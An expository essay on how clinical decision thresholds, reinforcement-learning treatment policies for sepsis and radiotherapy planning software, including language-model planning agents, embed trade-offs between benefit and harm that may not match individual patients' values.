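*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above the decision threshold, which is harm/(harm + benefit). Here, harm is the harm of treating a well patient and benefit is the benefit of treating a sick one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the doctor should treat patients just above that probability even though about nine out of ten of them are well. If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

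Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this threshold to medicine in 1975. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the option of a test, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

The simple formula assumes that treatment works, but *Threshold analysis* (2017) extends it to treatments that may fail. One way to do this is to assume that treatment works in a share *s* of sick patients and does the rest the same harm *H* as it would do to a well person. The threshold then becomes *H*/(*H* + *B*) divided by *s*, so a threshold of 0.1 doubles to 0.2 if the treatment works in half of sick patients.

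*B* and *H* depend on the patient's life as well as on the drug. Herman (1985), in *The Use of Patients' Preferences in Family Practice*, describes a student with a sore throat and a fever. He could wait a day or two for the result of a throat culture or start antibiotics at once, with a slight chance of an allergic reaction. He had an oral examination coming up, so he wanted the antibiotics immediately. An early recovery was worth more to him than to most people, which lowered his threshold. Herman notes that such preferences vary widely and that a doctor can hardly predict them without asking.

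### What the word "positive" hides

By the same formula, software that reports "treat" or "positive" whenever the probability exceeds *t* in effect applies the ratio *B*/*H* = (1 − *t*)/*t* to every patient.

| Threshold *t* | Implied ratio of benefit to harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |

Two patients each have a 30% probability of disease. Treatment brings a benefit *B* if the patient has the disease and a harm *H* if not. For the first patient *B* = 9*H*, and for the second *B* = *H*. Software with a threshold of 0.2 reports "treat" for both. On average, the first gains 2*H* from treatment (0.3 × 9*H* − 0.7*H*), while the second loses 0.4*H* (0.3*H* − 0.7*H*). If the doctor sees only the word "treat", neither doctor nor patient can discover that the second patient would be better off without treatment.

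A developer who chooses the threshold that makes the fewest errors has still weighed benefit against harm, perhaps without realising it, because counting errors treats a missed disease and a needless treatment as equally bad (*B* = *H*). With accurate probabilities, that threshold is 0.5, which would be too high for a cheap and harmless drug against a fatal infection.

Asking medical staff for the ratio is no safer. In *Trading treatment toxicity for survival in locally advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, researchers raised the hypothetical survival advantage of a more toxic treatment until each person was willing to choose it. 60% of patients but only 15% of staff would consider the treatment if it added 10 percentage points to three-year survival. Software using the staff's threshold would deny many patients a treatment they would want. The patients' thresholds varied widely and had no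 significant relation to age, sex or education, so a developer could not have worked them out from the medical record.

### The case against built-in thresholds

Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski argue in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (2022) that built-in thresholds are ethically problematic. Their main example is breast cancer screening.

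1. Many systems that read medical images produce a probability, for example that a mammogram shows cancer.
2. Someone must choose a threshold to turn this probability into a decision about whether to recall the woman for further investigation, typically a biopsy.
3. A lower threshold causes more false alarms and a higher one causes more missed cancers, so the choice requires a judgement about how bad each error is.
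4. Women differ in how they judge the two errors and in how much risk they will accept.
5. In medical care, this judgement should reflect the values of the patient concerned.

Therefore, a developer should not set one threshold for everybody. The first three steps are hard to dispute, since the third only restates the threshold formula in words. The fourth is an empirical claim, and the spread of answers in the lung cancer and testicular cancer studies makes it plausible for screening too. The fifth is a moral claim, and critics have the most room to disagree with it.

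Birch and his co-authors would accept either of two designs. In the first, the software shows the clinician a probability, and the clinician and patient decide whether it is high enough to act on. In the second, the software recommends an action using a threshold tailored to the patient's attitudes to risk, which it takes from a questionnaire like those financial advisers give investors. The questionnaire might ask whether the patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than miss a dangerous one. Patients could override their usual profile for a particular decision, and those with no preference would get a sensible default. If the training data were small or unrepresentative, the software should perhaps show a range instead of one exact probability.

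Both designs keep a clinician involved. In the team's survey of American patient-advocacy groups, most respondents were comfortable with AI only if a human also read the scan. Most also worried that a reader or an algorithm might hide uncertainty from them. Members of advocacy groups may well want more say than the average patient. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a news article about the work, reports that the team recommends only the design that shows doctors the probability, but the commentary itself also supports a tailored recommendation, as long as a clinician can overturn it.

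The article illustrates the usual practice with a threshold of 80%. That would mean an unnecessary follow-up does four times as much harm as finding a cancer does good, which almost nobody believes. The figure is only an example, but it shows how easily people can accept a reasonable-sounding threshold without working out the ratio of harm to benefit it implies.

Software that chooses between treatments can do the equivalent of showing the probability by showing the predicted outcomes of every option. The clinician can then see whether one option is better on every outcome, which a single recommendation would not reveal.

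### Time, numbers and consistency

The utility questions in the testicular cancer study took 25 to 75 minutes per patient, too long for a ten-minute appointment, and four of the 30 men still could not answer the ones about gambles. But a clinician rarely needs an exact utility. If reasonable thresholds for a treatment run from 0.1 to 0.5 and the software estimates a probability of 0.7, the decision is the same at any threshold in that range. The questions can be kept for patients whose probability falls inside the range, who can answer some of them at home.

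Patients and doctors may also misread the probabilities. "Halves your risk" can describe a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. For this reason, *Probabilities and preferences* (2008), an article on cancer treatment, recommends giving patients absolute numbers rather than relative ones. It also recommends overall probabilities rather than partial ones that patients have to combine. Clear numbers will help, but *Risk acceptance and risk aversion* lists communication with patients who struggle with numbers as a problem for future research. Tailoring the threshold to the patient doesn't solve this, because a patient who misunderstands risk will also give misleading answers to a questionnaire about it. Many people have never heard of overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed them, so they can hardly weigh it against a missed tumour.

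The objection about consistency is more serious. A single threshold gives two people with the same scan the same advice, while a flexible one could let a doctor quietly decide that some patients "wouldn't want" treatment. Herman cites evidence that a patient's race, sex, income and social class affect doctors' decisions, and a fixed threshold leaves less room for this influence. A screening programme's biopsy appointments are also limited, so a low threshold for anxious patients may make others wait longer.

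A default threshold would answer part of this objection if doctors had to record the patient's own reason for departing from it. An auditor could then check whether departures were more common for some groups and whether the patients had asked for them. But recording reasons would not ease the shortage of appointments. Where patients compete for the same resource, a programme has a good reason to limit how far each person's threshold can move, and the case for letting the patient's values decide is weaker than in, say, a choice between two drugs.

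### Preferences that change with the wording

The hardest objection to answer is that patients may have no stable risk preference for software to take into account. In a 1982 study, McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Some received the survival data as chances of living, and others received the same data as chances of dying. In all three populations, surgery looked better when the data were given as chances of living.

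A 90% chance of surviving an operation is a 10% chance of dying from it, so a patient's preference should not depend on which phrase the doctor uses. If it does, whoever writes the question can change the patient's threshold. The software would then present the questionnaire designer's influence as the patient's own values. With a fixed threshold, it would at least be clear who had chosen it.

Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein (2005) note that treatment recommendations from decision analysis often vary with the method used to measure preferences, although the methods are supposed to measure the same thing. In the testicular cancer study, the interviewer may also have affected the results. Patients had a mean *r* of 0.65 with one interviewer and 0.87 with the other, although both interviewers had trained to ask the questions in a standard way. The difference was nearly significant, and the researchers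 could not explain it.

Some of these changes in preference are reasonable, however. Surgery also became more attractive in the 1982 study when the researchers named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified, and when they gave life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities of survival. Naming the treatment gives patients new information, while a life expectancy leaves out the risk of dying early, which a cautious patient wants to know. Only the switch between describing outcomes as survival and as death leaves the facts unchanged. Because each group saw only one version, the study shows that wording changed some people's choices, but not how many would have chosen the same treatment either way.

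A fixed threshold has the same problem, because a developer who sets it with a panel of experts has to describe the outcomes to them, and the wording affected the physicians too.

The obvious remedy is for the clinician or the software to say that 90 of 100 patients survive the operation and 10 die, and then to ask the question again the other way round. Many decision aids (materials that help patients compare options) could easily include both versions. Herman also advises doctors to ask about personal experience when a patient has a strong preference. One of his patients went home instead of having a blood transfusion and an operation, after her husband became extremely anxious. It later emerged that the husband's father had died of hepatitis following a transfusion six months earlier. Asking about such events gives the doctor a chance to correct a mistaken idea of the risk.

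In the study of toxic treatment for lung cancer, patients gave similar answers when the researchers repeated the procedure, which offers some further reassurance that they were not simply inventing preferences on the spot. But the same wording may push people in the same direction each time, so consistent answers do not rule out framing effects. A better test would change the wording between the two occasions.

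Suppose a clinician asks about a patient's preferences using two different wordings, and her answers imply a treatment threshold of 0.1 with one and 0.3 with the other. If her probability of disease is 0.5, she should have the treatment under either threshold, and if it is 0.05, she should not. If it is 0.2, the recommendation depends on which wording is used. More discussion may help her settle on one answer, but if it does not, balanced presentation and repeated questions give no reason to prefer either. The software could use a default threshold, but this would again be based on somebody else's ratio of benefit to harm.

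## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

A treatment threshold applies to one decision, but doctors in intensive care make linked decisions every few hours, and a dose that helps a patient now may cause problems later. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to work out good sequences of doses from hospital records, with "good" defined by the reward they choose.

### The AI Clinician

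Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Doctors maintain the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about the best balance between the two. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends doses of both.

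They trained it on 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. They took up to 72 hours of each record, divided it into 4-hour steps, and described the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as age, earlier illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, each representing one possible state of a patient. The team split the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, including none, which gives 25 possible actions.

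The reward comes at the end of each record: +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, and −100 if not. Every earlier step has a reward of 0, so the algorithm has to work out how far each dose contributed to the result. It stores a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* and action *a*, which estimates the reward that will eventually follow. A standard rule for improving the estimate is

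*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward at this step, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and the next dose. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on what happened next, and α sets how much of that gap to close. The discount factor γ, which is 0.99 in the AI Clinician, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the old estimate is 40, the estimate for the next state and dose is 60, and α is 0.1. With no reward at this step, the gap is 0.99 × 60 − 40 = 19.4, so the old estimate rises to 41.94. Over many passes through the records, the effect of the final +100 or −100 spreads back to the estimates for earlier doses.

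Komorowski and colleagues used this rule to score the doses doctors had given. To find better doses, they counted how often each dose had led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They used these counts to calculate the values of a random policy, switched every state to its highest-valued dose, and repeated these two steps until no recommendation changed.

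They then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because those records did not include survival at 90 days. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the policy recommended. Under the policy, patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the policy's advice significantly shifted the doses doctors chose.

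### What a survival reward leaves out

The algorithm receives the same reward, +100, whether a patient goes home well after sepsis or survives but can no longer live alone or follow a conversation. The reward does not account for days on a ventilator, painful procedures, or a patient's wish to avoid them.

In an invented example, 80 of every 100 patients survive under one policy, 10 of them with severe disability, and 82 survive under another, 40 of them with severe disability. The average reward is 60 for the first policy (0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 100) and 64 for the second, so the algorithm selects the second. A patient who gives severe disability a utility of 0.5 would prefer the first, whose expected utility is 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the second. Most of the seriously ill people whom Fried and colleagues questioned would prefer the first policy by a wider margin, since they would refuse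 treatment that left them severely disabled.

The survival reward can reasonably be defended. Sepsis is an emergency, most patients presumably want to live, and the choice between a little more fluid and a little more vasopressor may not involve any trade-off between survival and later disability. For a patient who has accepted full treatment, survival could be a good enough guide. The defence is weaker for a patient who has not, because the policy recommends "no drug", one of the 25 actions, only where it is predicted to increase survival.

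Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that hospitals cannot electronically record some of the fluid that patients lose, so the AI Clinician might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it. A doctor at the bedside can correct that mistake by looking at the patient, but can learn that the patient wants to limit treatment only by asking or by reading a note from someone who asked. Habli and colleagues also warn of sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Later work, such as Jia (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, addresses safer policies for sepsis.

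Researchers still often use rewards of this kind. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) list three in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. The first gives a bonus for survival and an equal penalty for death, as in the AI Clinician. The second adds penalties during treatment if the patient's organ failure or blood lactate gets worse. The third subtracts the patient's score on NEWS2, a hospital warning scale based on vital signs, at every step and adds a final reward for the outcome. The extra terms show sooner whether a dose is working, but they all measure the patient's physiology.

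### Refusals in the training data

Preferences can also distort what the algorithm learns about the effects of treatment. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients in the same recorded state, 80 want full treatment and 20 have declined any escalation. Doctors give the 80 either a high or a low dose of a drug out of habit. The dose makes no difference to these patients, and a quarter die on either one. The other 20 all get the low dose, and 12 of them die because they have also declined ventilation and dialysis.

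| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Want full treatment | 60 patients, 15 die | 20 patients, 5 die |
| Declined escalation | none | 20 patients, 12 die |
| All | 25% die | 42.5% die |

An algorithm without data on who declined escalation can learn only from the bottom row. With rewards of ±100, the high dose averages +50 and the low dose +15, so the algorithm recommends the high dose to everyone. The 80 then get a stronger drug for no benefit, and the algorithm recommends escalation to the 20 who refused it. Statisticians call the refusal an unmeasured confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the data.

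The AI Clinician's developers saw part of this problem. They excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, because doctors were no longer trying to maximise those patients' survival and the policy might have learned spurious actions from their treatment. The developers had to infer withdrawal from the records. They assumed it when a patient had received vasopressors at some point, had stopped receiving them by the end of the data collection period, and died within 24 hours of the end of that period.

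This rule excludes many patients who moved to comfort care. But it keeps those who refused vasopressors from the start, because they never received any. It also keeps patients who accepted a low dose, declined a higher one, and died while still receiving the drug, as well as those who died a week after stopping. The rule may also introduce a bias, because it removes patients who died soon after stopping vasopressors but keeps those who stopped and lived, which makes stopping look safer than it was.

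How much this matters is unclear. Refusals could partly explain why the policy recommends vasopressors so much more often than doctors gave them. Doctors may also have used them too little, as Komorowski and colleagues suggest, citing other research that supports early low doses. Sicker patients tend to get more drugs and to die more often, so if the 48 variables do not fully capture how ill patients are, the comparison is biased in the opposite direction, against the drugs.

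One remedy is to record each patient's limits on treatment and train the policy only on patients who had none. Tan and colleagues list 48 variables, which they describe as the standard set in this field, and none of them records such limits. Discharge summaries sometimes mention them, so developers could recover at least some refusals from existing records. A policy trained this way would apply only to patients who want full treatment, and its users would need a way to identify those patients.

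### Policies that take the weights as an input

If the records contain a second outcome, the simplest remedy for an incomplete reward is a weighted sum, like the earlier score for survival and incontinence. For example, survival could have a weight of *w* and freedom from disability a weight of 1 − *w*. The developer has to fix *w* before training, and the resulting policy is right only for that value. A patient who weighs the two outcomes differently needs another policy, trained from the beginning.

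Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids the retraining by making the weight *w* an input. The algorithm trains on many values of *w* and learns *Q*(*s*, *a*, *w*) instead of *Q*(*s*, *a*), so a doctor can enter a new weight at the bedside and get the matching recommendation. It aims to find a set of Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on the other.

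*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) compared three flexible policies with three fixed ones on patient records from MIMIC-IV, a large intensive-care database. Two of the fixed policies were trained with equal weights, and the third was trained to imitate the doctors. One flexible policy appends the weights to the description of the patient, and another uses them to adjust how the network processes that description. The most successful was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which treats the patient's history as a sequence and predicts the next dose.

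No doctor used any of these policies, so the team had to estimate how well they would have worked. One method, weighted importance sampling, averages the results of past patients but gives more weight to those whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Each patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of

probability that the policy gives this dose / probability that doctors gave this dose

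These products can become very large. If the new policy is twice as likely as doctors to give the recorded dose at each of 18 steps, the patient's weight is 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, and a few such patients can dominate the average. The other method, fitted *Q* evaluation, estimates the *Q* values of the new policy from the old records and averages them over patients' first steps. Its estimates vary less but depend on the fitted model being right.

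The table compares the transformer with two of the fixed policies, CQL and DDQN. Higher scores are better, and the numbers in brackets are the widths of the confidence intervals.

| Weight on survival | Transformer, importance sampling | CQL, importance sampling | Transformer, fitted *Q* | DDQN, fitted *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.864 (0.040) | 0.883 (0.003) | 0.643 | 0.568 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 (0.270) | 0.883 (0.006) | 0.575 | 0.571 |
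| 0.7 | 0.912 (0.498) | 0.883 (0.011) | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| 1.0 | 0.913 (0.621) | 0.883 (0.005) | 0.529 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that flexible policies are promising and that the transformer adapts better than the fixed ones, but their results only partly support this. With importance sampling, the transformer's lead at high weights on survival is tiny compared with the width of its interval, and CQL scored higher at five of the eleven weights tested. With fitted *Q* evaluation, the transformer scored highest at weights from 0.1 to 0.7, but DDQN did better from 0.8 upwards. A patient who cared only about survival would therefore get a better estimated result from DDQN, which was trained for equal weights, than from the transformer. The benchmark also left out fixed policies trained separately for each weight, which would have been the fairest test of whether flexibility reduces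 performance.

The benchmark's second goal was a short hospital stay, which Bansal and Sharma treat as a way to save hospital resources. Many patients want to go home soon, but they might not want their doctor to lower their chance of survival to free a bed. The same software could let each patient decide how much disability or discomfort should count if the records contained those outcomes.

### A reward learned from discharge summaries

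Tan and colleagues tried to derive a richer reward from doctors' discharge summaries. For 25,370 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, they used a language model to score the patient's course from 1 to 5 based on the summary. Scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died, 3 is for survival with a very poor outcome, 4 is for partial recovery, and 5 is for good recovery.

They then paired patients with different scores and trained a neural network to give a reward to each 4-hour step, so that the patient with the better score had the higher total. If the totals for patients *i* and *j* are *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ, the model's probability that *i* had the better course is

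exp(*R*ᵢ) / [exp(*R*ᵢ) + exp(*R*ⱼ)]

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. Pairs count more in training if their scores are further apart and if their summaries contain more information about sepsis treatment. The network learns rewards for single doses, although the language model scored only whole stays.

Tan and colleagues call these comparisons preferences, the usual technical term, but no patient expressed a preference. The team instructed the language model to act as an expert intensive-care doctor and gave it text written by clinicians. Three clinicians checked 150 summaries and agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other (0.910 and 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the scores reflect clinicians' judgement.

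Their judgement of a good course may not match the patient's. The instructions say that a move to hospice, or a do-not-resuscitate order combined with a plan not to escalate treatment, strongly favours a score of 3. A patient who chose comfort care and received it would therefore usually score below one who survived with serious lasting limitations. The scale also puts an abrupt death that doctors might have prevented (1) below a prolonged and expected one (2). This ordering makes sense for judging treatment quality, but some patients would much rather die quickly.

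The learned reward still covers more than survival, because the scores take account of permanent brain damage and new dependence on dialysis. To compare policies, the team measured how far doctors' doses had been from each policy's recommendations and whether patients did worse when the distance was greater. The new policy did about as well on mortality as one trained on survival alone, and it did better on recovery than policies trained on the older rewards. Each standard deviation of extra distance from its recommendations was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and off organ support in the first week. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

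The team acknowledges that these are associations in real patient records. Patients whose treatment differed more from the policy also received higher doses of fluid and vasopressor, which the team takes as a sign that the policy achieves good results with less treatment. But in milder cases the policy recommends very little treatment, so doctors who departed from it mostly gave more, and some of that association would appear whether or not the advice was good. The team measured treatment burden by average dose, which doesn't capture how patients experienced the treatment.

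### Weights from a questionnaire

Butler and colleagues (2018) proposed basing the weight on patients' own answers to yes-or-no questions. A statistical model estimates a hidden preference from the answers, and a form of *Q*-learning uses it to choose between two treatments at a single point in time. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) extends this to several stages, more than two treatments and questions with more than two possible answers. Its method, APP-RL, uses the objective given at the start, in which Φ(*H*) is the weight on efficacy and the remaining weight is on toxicity.

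To estimate *H*, they assume that the probability of answering "yes" to a question is

1 / (1 + exp[−(α₀ + α₁*H*)])

where α₀ sets how common "yes" is and α₁ how strongly the answer depends on the preference. One of the questions in their simulations has α₀ = −1.64 and α₁ = 2.35, so the chance of a "yes" rises from 16% at *H* = 0 to 67% at *H* = 1. Another has 0.42 and 0.16, and the chance rises only from 60% to 64%, so the answer says almost nothing about the preference. The method estimates the α values and the patients' preferences together, going back and forth between them until they settle.

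Patients answer again at each stage, so someone who cared mostly about efficacy before the first stage can give toxicity more weight before the second. APP-RL works out the best rule for the last stage first, then works backward, choosing each earlier rule on the assumption that patients will follow the later ones. Each rule is a decision tree, which a doctor can read.

The questionnaire might also help with hidden refusals. APP-RL assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics and answers, treatment was effectively assigned at random. This assumption is more believable if the answers show who wanted to limit treatment. It would fail if patients told their doctor something important that the questionnaire did not cover.

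All the results come from simulated patients. With one stage and two treatments, APP-RL found the best treatment for 87% of patients when it learned from 300 patients and 97% when it learned from 1,000, compared with 71% and 77% for the method by Butler and colleagues. The comparison favours APP-RL because the correct rule in the simulation was itself a small decision tree, while the older method used linear models. In a test with two stages and three treatments at each, APP-RL learned from 1,000 patients, with equal penalties for wrong choices. It chose both treatments correctly for 92% of patients when the true rule was a tree and 82% when it was not, compared with 11% for guessing.

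These simulations do not test whether the method can adapt treatment to a patient's preferences, which is the feature that matters most here. In the one-stage versions, Zhong and Wang constructed the outcomes so that the best treatment depended only on two or three medical characteristics. Their trees also split patients by characteristics and not by questionnaire answers, so the one-stage trees always give medically identical patients the same treatment, even though the objective would allow different ones. In the two-stage version, earlier answers can affect the second treatment indirectly, because the tree can use an estimate of how well the first stage suited the patient. It would be easy to let the tree split on the estimated preference, and a useful simulation would then include patients whose best treatment depends on it.

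Another difficulty is that the zero point of *H* is set by convention in models of this type, usually at the average respondent. Questionnaire answers can show that one patient cares more about efficacy than another, but the formula weights efficacy and toxicity equally at *H* = 0, though the average patient may care far more about one of them. Some direct trade-off questions, like those in the time trade-off method, could anchor the scale.

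### Testing a policy on old records

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5 and of the doctors' own decisions at 56.9, on the scale from −100 to +100. Even if those estimates were perfectly accurate, they would show only that the policy saves more lives, because the reward includes nothing but survival. In the invented comparison of 80 and 82 survivors, the second policy would score higher regardless of how many patients it left disabled or how much they minded being disabled.

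Any confounding in the records also biases the estimates. If patients who decline escalation receive low doses and die more often in the training data, the same will be true of the patients set aside for testing, and the test will seem to confirm that high doses save lives. Data from other hospitals do not solve this, since patients decline treatment there too.

Tan and colleagues judge policies on outcomes such as time off organ support, instead of on the reward used in training. This is an improvement because it avoids one form of circularity, in which a policy scores well just because it is judged on its own training objective. But clinicians still chose the outcomes from what hospitals recorded, and nobody asked the patients how much those outcomes mattered to them.

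In Zhong and Wang's two-stage simulations, over 85% of patients did better by their own standards than they had under their original treatment. This could be calculated because the patients were simulated and their true preferences were known. To repeat the calculation for real people, researchers would need to record patients' preferences before treatment, ask survivors about their lives afterwards, and run a randomised trial to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of refusals. Many sepsis patients are too ill to fill in a questionnaire, so some answers would have to come from relatives or from a conversation held before the illness.

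## Radiotherapy planning and its trade-offs between side effects

Radiotherapy software usually accounts for side effects better than sepsis policies trained only on survival, which give them no weight. Its cost function penalises radiation to healthy organs as well as too little radiation to the tumour. But somebody has to choose how much each organ counts, and that choice can determine which side effect the patient is more likely to get.

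### How inverse planning works

In inverse planning, the planner specifies the doses and the software works backward to the beams. A doctor first outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a CT scan, which the software divides into about a million small cubes called voxels. The doctor and the planner then set dose goals, for example 70 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) to the tumour and no more than 45 Gy to the spinal cord. The software splits the beams into roughly 10,000 narrow beamlets and adjusts their intensities to minimise a cost function such as

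*F* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ)²

Here *j* stands for the tumour or an organ, *g*ⱼ is its dose goal, *w*ⱼ is its weight, and *d*ᵢ is the dose to voxel *i* within it. For a healthy organ, the penalty normally applies only to doses above the goal. Some limits, such as the one for the spinal cord, may be absolute, in which case the software rejects any plan that exceeds them.

In difficult cases, the doctor says what the plan should achieve, the planner adjusts the objective function to try to achieve it, and they repeat this until the plan is satisfactory or time runs out (Craft, 2013, *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*). The penalties in this function often have no clear clinical meaning. A planner who doubles the weight on a salivary gland cannot tell from the formula how this will affect the patient's mouth.

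### From dose to side effect

A complication model converts the dose to an organ into the probability of a side effect. Langendijk, Hoebers and colleagues (2021), in *National Protocol for Model-Based Selection for Proton Therapy*, give the models that Dutch hospitals use for head and neck cancer. The probability of moderate to severe dry mouth six months after treatment is

1 / (1 + exp[−(−1.507 + 0.052*D*)])

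where *D* is the mean dose in Gy to the parotid, a large salivary gland, on the side away from the tumour. This version is for patients who had no dry mouth before treatment. At 20 Gy the risk is 39%, and at 30 Gy it is 51%. The team fitted the model to patients' own answers to the question "Have you had a dry mouth?", so a patient-reported outcome can affect a plan through the complication model.

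The model for trouble swallowing has the same form, with −3.303 + 0.024 × (mean dose to the mouth + mean dose to the upper throat muscle) inside the round brackets. The outcome it predicts is a clinician's rating that the patient can eat only soft or puréed food, or has worse trouble swallowing.

With these two models, we can trace a weight's effect on the patient. Suppose the goal is a mean dose of 20 Gy each for the parotid and the swallowing structures, but the tumour's position makes the two mean doses add up to 60 Gy whatever the planner does. The software must then split 20 Gy of excess dose between them, and with squared penalties it does so in inverse proportion to their weights.

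| Weights, parotid : swallowing | Parotid dose | Swallowing dose | Risk of dry mouth | Risk of trouble swallowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 25 Gy | 35 Gy | 45% | 16% |
| 1 : 1 | 30 Gy | 30 Gy | 51% | 13% |
| 1 : 3 | 35 Gy | 25 Gy | 58% | 11% |

The tumour dose is the same in all three rows. If the cost function leaves out an organ, the software can put excess dose there without penalty. Langendijk and colleagues faced this risk when they updated the swallowing model. In the new data, one small throat muscle was the only remaining predictor from the original model. They feared that planners using such a model would push the dose into the mouth, so they added the mouth to the formula.

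### Dry mouth or trouble swallowing

Suppose that a patient with throat cancer can have either of two plans with equal tumour control. The figures are invented. Plan X carries a 35% risk of lasting dry mouth and a 15% risk of trouble swallowing. Plan Y carries 20% and 27%. If the patient minds trouble swallowing *k* times as much as dry mouth, the expected harm, counted in units of one case of dry mouth, is

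X: 0.35 + 0.15*k*  Y: 0.20 + 0.27*k*

Plan X is better when 0.12*k* > 0.15, which means when *k* is above 1.25. An algorithm that minimises the total number of complications sets *k* to 1 and chooses plan Y, which scores 0.47 against 0.50 for X. For a patient who would rather sip water all day than give up solid food, and has *k* = 2, X is clearly better, with a score of 0.65 against 0.74 for Y.

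The Dutch protocol also sets *k* to 1, giving trouble swallowing and dry mouth equal weight. Insurance pays for proton therapy, which can spare healthy tissue better than ordinary photon radiotherapy, if the models predict a large enough reduction in side effects. For moderate or worse complications, the predicted risk must fall by at least 10 percentage points for one complication, or by 15 points for dry mouth and trouble swallowing combined. A patient whose risks would fall by 9 points for swallowing and 4 for dry mouth does not qualify on these grounds, but a patient whose risks would fall by 4 points for swallowing and 11 for dry mouth does. If trouble swallowing matters twice as much as dry mouth to both patients (*k* = 2), the one who is turned down would have gained more (2 × 9 + 4 = 22, against 2 × 4 + 11 = 19).

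The Dutch society of radiation oncologists approved these thresholds, and Langendijk and colleagues call the summed ones "arbitrarily chosen". A funding rule needs a common scale, for the same reasons a health service needs average utilities. But the protocol also lets planners use the models to design the plan itself, where using the same weighting for every patient is harder to justify.

### Planning from past plans

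Many hospitals are short of the time needed to adjust the weights by hand. In knowledge-based planning, software learns from past plans which doses are achievable for a given anatomy, and uses this to guide a new patient's plan. Some deep-learning systems predict the dose in every voxel, and an optimiser then looks for beams that reproduce the prediction, a step called dose mimicking.

Software that learns from past plans can reproduce past planners' priorities even if nobody enters them as weights. If a hospital's planners protected the salivary glands at the expense of the throat muscles, its library will contain low doses to the glands and higher doses to the muscles, and the model will predict the same pattern for the next patient. Some past patients may have asked for the opposite, but unless the library records the reason, the model cannot distinguish their plans from noise. The size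 of the effect would depend on how consistent the planners had been. In *Personalized treatment planning with a model of radiation therapy outcomes*, Smith, Kim and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that planning from historical cases can save time and avoid demonstrably poor plans, but say that it gives up some personalisation.

Reinforcement-learning planners adjust the settings step by step and receive a reward that depends on the resulting doses. *RadOncGym* (2026), which presents a framework for dose mimicking, cites earlier planners of this kind for cervical and prostate cancer. Experts have to write the reward, so it contains their weights.

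The newest planners are language-model agents. Yang, Wu and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to a commercial planning system and had it plan treatment for 20 past patients with head and neck cancer (*Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, 2025). In each round, the model received the current doses, the penalties and the results of earlier rounds, wrote out its reasoning, and proposed new dose limits. It had no past plans to learn from, but without guidance on sensible ranges for the settings, its plans gave healthy organs significantly more radiation.

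With the guidance, the agent's plans gave a lower average dose to the pharynx (39.9 Gy against 47.5) and the left parotid (19.2 against 22.7) than the hospital's plans, but a higher maximum dose to the brainstem (24.6 against 22.1). They also fitted the high-dose region more tightly to the tumour. The quality measures covered only the size, shape or evenness of the dose, not patient-reported outcomes or patients' preferences.

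The attending oncologist had set the goals for the parotids, mouth, larynx and pharynx, and may have considered what the patient wanted. For some organs the oncologist gave no figure, so the agent determined how far to spare them. Where a parotid overlapped the tumour area, human planners tended to protect other organs first, while the agent still reduced the dose to the parotid. Yang and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it is also a trade-off between side effects that no person had specified.

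*Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes a similar experiment on 35 cervical cancer cases, in which two general-purpose models adjusted the settings in response to dose summaries. The models took an average of 16.3 and 9.8 minutes per plan. Speed and dose are useful measures, but they don't show whether a planner chose the side effect the patient would mind less.

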